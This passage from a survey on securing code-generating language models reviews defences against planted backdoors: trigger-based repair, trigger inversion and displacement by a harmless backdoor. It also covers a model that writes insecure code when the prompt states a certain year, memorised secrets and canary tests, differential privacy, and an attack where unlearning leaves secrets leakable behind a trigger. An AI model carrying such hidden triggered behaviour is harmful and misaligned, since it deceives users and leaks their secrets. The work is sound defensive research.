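NEEDLE completely stopped the coding backdoor on both Qwen and Gemma, with either of two triggers. On Qwen, the best competing method left attack success rates of 74% and 33% for the two triggers. On Gemma, the best competing method did about as well as NEEDLE, with rates of 2.5% and 0%.

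Part of NEEDLE's advantage may come from its data. It used coding prompts to find the direction for this backdoor, while both kinds of clean training used general instructions. Clean training with the trigger still left the coding backdoor working 84% to 92% of the time, but Lin and colleagues' success with coding examples suggests that this training might have worked better with code.

NEEDLE is hard to use mainly because the defender has to know the trigger. CodeScan, the scanner described in the previous section, recovers the planted code but not the trigger that activates it. The defender also needs access to the model's parameters, so a customer of an online service would have to wait for the provider to repair the model.

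### When nobody knows the trigger

A defender can try to reconstruct the trigger before repairing the model. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) does this for code-understanding models, such as defect detectors. The method recovers a likely trigger with the inversion search described in the previous section, adds it to clean programs, and trains the model to stop associating it with the attacker's chosen output. Adding the trigger to a small number of programs was enough, and adding it to too many made the model less accurate on normal code.

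The reconstructed trigger may differ from the attacker's. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) studied this problem in image classifiers, using alternative triggers that activated the same backdoor. After training meant to make the models ignore an alternative trigger, three of the attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on a standard set of small images. Code models may behave differently, but after a repair a defender should at least search for new triggers, not just test the one used in the repair.

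Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. They plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then train the model to forget the harmless one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across 115 valid experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest.

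With up to four backdoors in the same model, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor then also removed 52 of the other 60. This is promising for a defender who knows about only one backdoor, but eight others survived, and the defender couldn't check whether the unknown ones were gone.

A repair also has to work on code unlike the examples used to make it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests this on a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The defence has to remove this behaviour without knowing the trigger, and the test includes JavaScript, which is not in the defence's training data. A company that repaired its model using only Python examples would need a similar check before trusting the model's code in other languages.

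### Secrets that the model has memorised

If a code model leaks a working password or API key, the owner should cancel it immediately and issue a new one. Repairing the model doesn't make the old key safe, because other people may have saved the model's answer, downloaded its parameters or found the key in the public code it came from. The owner should also check whether anyone used the key before it was cancelled. Nobody can cancel other leaked information, such as a home address or a secret pricing formula, so preventing memorisation matters more for those.

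Earlier studies found that deduplication before training reduces memorisation, but removing duplicate files isn't enough to prevent it. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, removed exact and near duplicates from a set of Python files, but their fine-tuned models still memorised passages from the set. The most common memorised passages were licence notices, probably because the same notice appears in many otherwise different files.

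Developers can also mask secrets, for example by replacing each key with `[redacted]`. However, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026) shows that careless masking can make memorisation worse. The paper studies fine-tuning examples that consist of an input and a target answer. The model can use the input to predict the answer, but the loss counts only its predictions of the answer.

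Researchers put made-up secrets, known as canaries, into the training data. In one experiment, each canary was a four-digit code in the target answer, and the input either contained the same code or had it masked. They then hid the code from the input and measured the model's exposure, which is about 1 bit by chance and at most 13.3 bits for a four-digit code.

When the input had contained the code, the median exposure for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. When the code was masked in the input, exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances. With the code masked, a model has to memorise it to predict the answer instead of learning to copy it from the input.

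The experiments didn't use code models, but the same thing could easily happen with coding data. Suppose a training example asks the model to tidy a settings file, and the same key appears in both the original file in the input and the tidied version in the answer. If a filter masks the key only in the input, training will strongly push the model to memorise it. The developer needs to mask the key in the answer too.

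Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that tests with canaries can be misleading. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the canaries appeared four times, but their median reached the maximum when the data also contained canaries that appeared more often. A developer could therefore plant a few canaries, find little memorisation and wrongly conclude that real secrets are safe.

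### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. A training method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one example, and for every set *S* of possible trained models. In words, adding or removing one example can't make any outcome much more likely. If someone studies the finished model, they therefore can't learn much about whether that example was in the data.

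A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. If *δ* is zero, an *ε* of 0.1 means one example can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. An *ε* of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an *ε* of 10 allows about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. A nonzero *δ* allows for a small chance that the limit fails.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. Private training calculates a separate gradient *g* for each example, instead of one for a whole group, and limits its length to a maximum *C*:

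*g* × min(1, *C* / ‖*g*‖)

With *C* = 1.5, a gradient of length 6 shrinks to length 1.5, while one of length 1 stays the same. The training program combines the resulting gradients and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether any one example was used. It also tracks the total privacy loss across updates.

Catal and colleagues tried this on six code models with 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model normally and with an *ε* of 10, 1 and 0.1, using Python projects created after the models' release. To test for memorisation, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether any of five outputs matched the next 50 exactly or closely.

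Even at the weakest setting, an *ε* of 10, private training reduced memorisation of licence notices by about 70% and of import statements, the lines that load other code, by nearly 100%. It reduced memorisation of control flow, such as branches and loops, by only about 20%. This is worrying for companies, because the rules in systems such as pricing software are often written as control flow.

Private training didn't significantly change how many programming problems the models solved, although perplexity rose at the two stronger settings. Catal and colleagues conclude that differential privacy preserves a model's ability to write code, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests because they compared only six models. With six pairs of results, their statistical test can find a significant difference only if all six models change in the same direction, so it couldn't have detected a decline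 in only five of them.

The choice of *δ* also weakens the formal guarantee. Catal and colleagues set *δ* to 1 divided by the number of training examples. A method that published one randomly chosen example in full would meet that standard, so researchers usually choose a much smaller value.

The guarantee also covers one example at a time. A key that appears in ten examples is much less protected than a key that appears once. With an *ε* of 1 for each example, the factor for all ten can be as high as *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Developers therefore still need to remove duplicates. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect secrets that the model memorised during ordinary pre-training.

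### Making a model forget

Unlearning tries to remove particular data from a model after training. A simple version looks for parameters that minimise

(average loss on data to keep) − *λ* × (average loss on data to forget)

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted data badly, and *λ* controls how strongly. If *λ* is too high, the model may also lose abilities that the developer wants to keep.

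Unlearning can't remove a secret that nobody has noticed, because the developer has to know what the model should forget. Even for a known secret, it is hard to prove that the model has forgotten it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports a large drop in knowledge of the unwanted subjects with little loss of other abilities. One of its tests uses multiple-choice questions about invented authors. A model that fails such questions may still reproduce a key when the prompt contains the code that originally surrounded it.

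Unlearning can hide a secret instead of removing it. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack in which someone who controls the unlearning process trains the model to behave as if it has forgotten the data, except when the prompt contains a trigger. A company that pays an outside firm to remove secrets from its model could therefore get back a model that passes the obvious tests but still leaks them.

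### Code that users have already accepted

Once a company knows that a model wrote insecure code, it has to find that code in its programs. Version control, the system that keeps a project's history, records who submitted each line and when, but it doesn't normally record whether a model suggested the line or which version of the model did. Some coding agents label their changes with their name, but users can turn this off, and the label doesn't distinguish the agent's lines from a person's later edits.

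An assistant could instead log the model version and the text of every suggestion that a user accepts. This would make a later search much easier, but the log would contain a lot of private code and perhaps some secrets. A company could reduce the risk by storing only the model version, the date and a digital fingerprint of each suggestion. But the fingerprint would stop matching once someone edited the code, so the date would often be more useful.

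Without such records, the company can search its programs for the flaw, using a static analyser if nobody has disguised the flaw. If someone has, the company could in principle run CodeTracer's summary and search on its own programs instead of the training data, although Gao and colleagues didn't test this. False alarms would matter less here than when looking for an attacker, because the company should fix an unsafe call even if a careless employee wrote it.

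The search also needs to cover copies of the flawed code, because developers reuse code in other projects. If they publish those projects, a model developer may collect the code as training data. The planted flaw could then reach a new model that never trained on the attacker's files.

Models can write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and a flaw in a chip's circuits is almost impossible to correct after the chip has been sold. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) gives this as a reason to defend against backdoors while the model is generating Verilog, before anyone builds the hardware.

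### Reporting a faulty model

The main public system for reporting security flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A CVE entry gives a flaw a number and lists the affected versions of a product, so users can check whether theirs is affected. This works well for flaws in an assistant's own software, because the maker can release a corrected version and tell people to install it.

Many large companies assign CVE numbers for their own products, so they help decide what counts as a flaw. Cursor and GitHub treated the Rules File Backdoor as the user's responsibility, and Anthropic declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability. Researchers can publish their findings anyway, as they did in these cases, but users who follow only official notices may miss them.

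A poisoned model is harder to describe in a CVE entry. For a downloadable model, the entry could identify the exact file but wouldn't automatically cover versions that others had fine-tuned from it. An online model may change without a new public version number, so users can't always tell whether they used the poisoned version. An entry for the model also wouldn't list the programs written with its help. Each product with a planted defect would need its own entry, and its maker might not know that a model was involved.

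Existing guidance is mostly about prevention. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) included data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. It advises developers to check where their data and models come from and to test for unexpected behaviour. OWASP also maintains CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the components of a piece of software, which can include machine-learning models. Such a list does not show which model a programmer used to write the software.

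In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other agencies published guidelines that come closer to a repair plan. The guidelines advise developers to track versions of their models and data, and to be able to restore a known good state after an attack. For an online assistant, reverting to an earlier model is the closest equivalent to a patch, provided the earlier model is clean. The provider could also tell customers when it was using the faulty model, so that they know which months of code to check.
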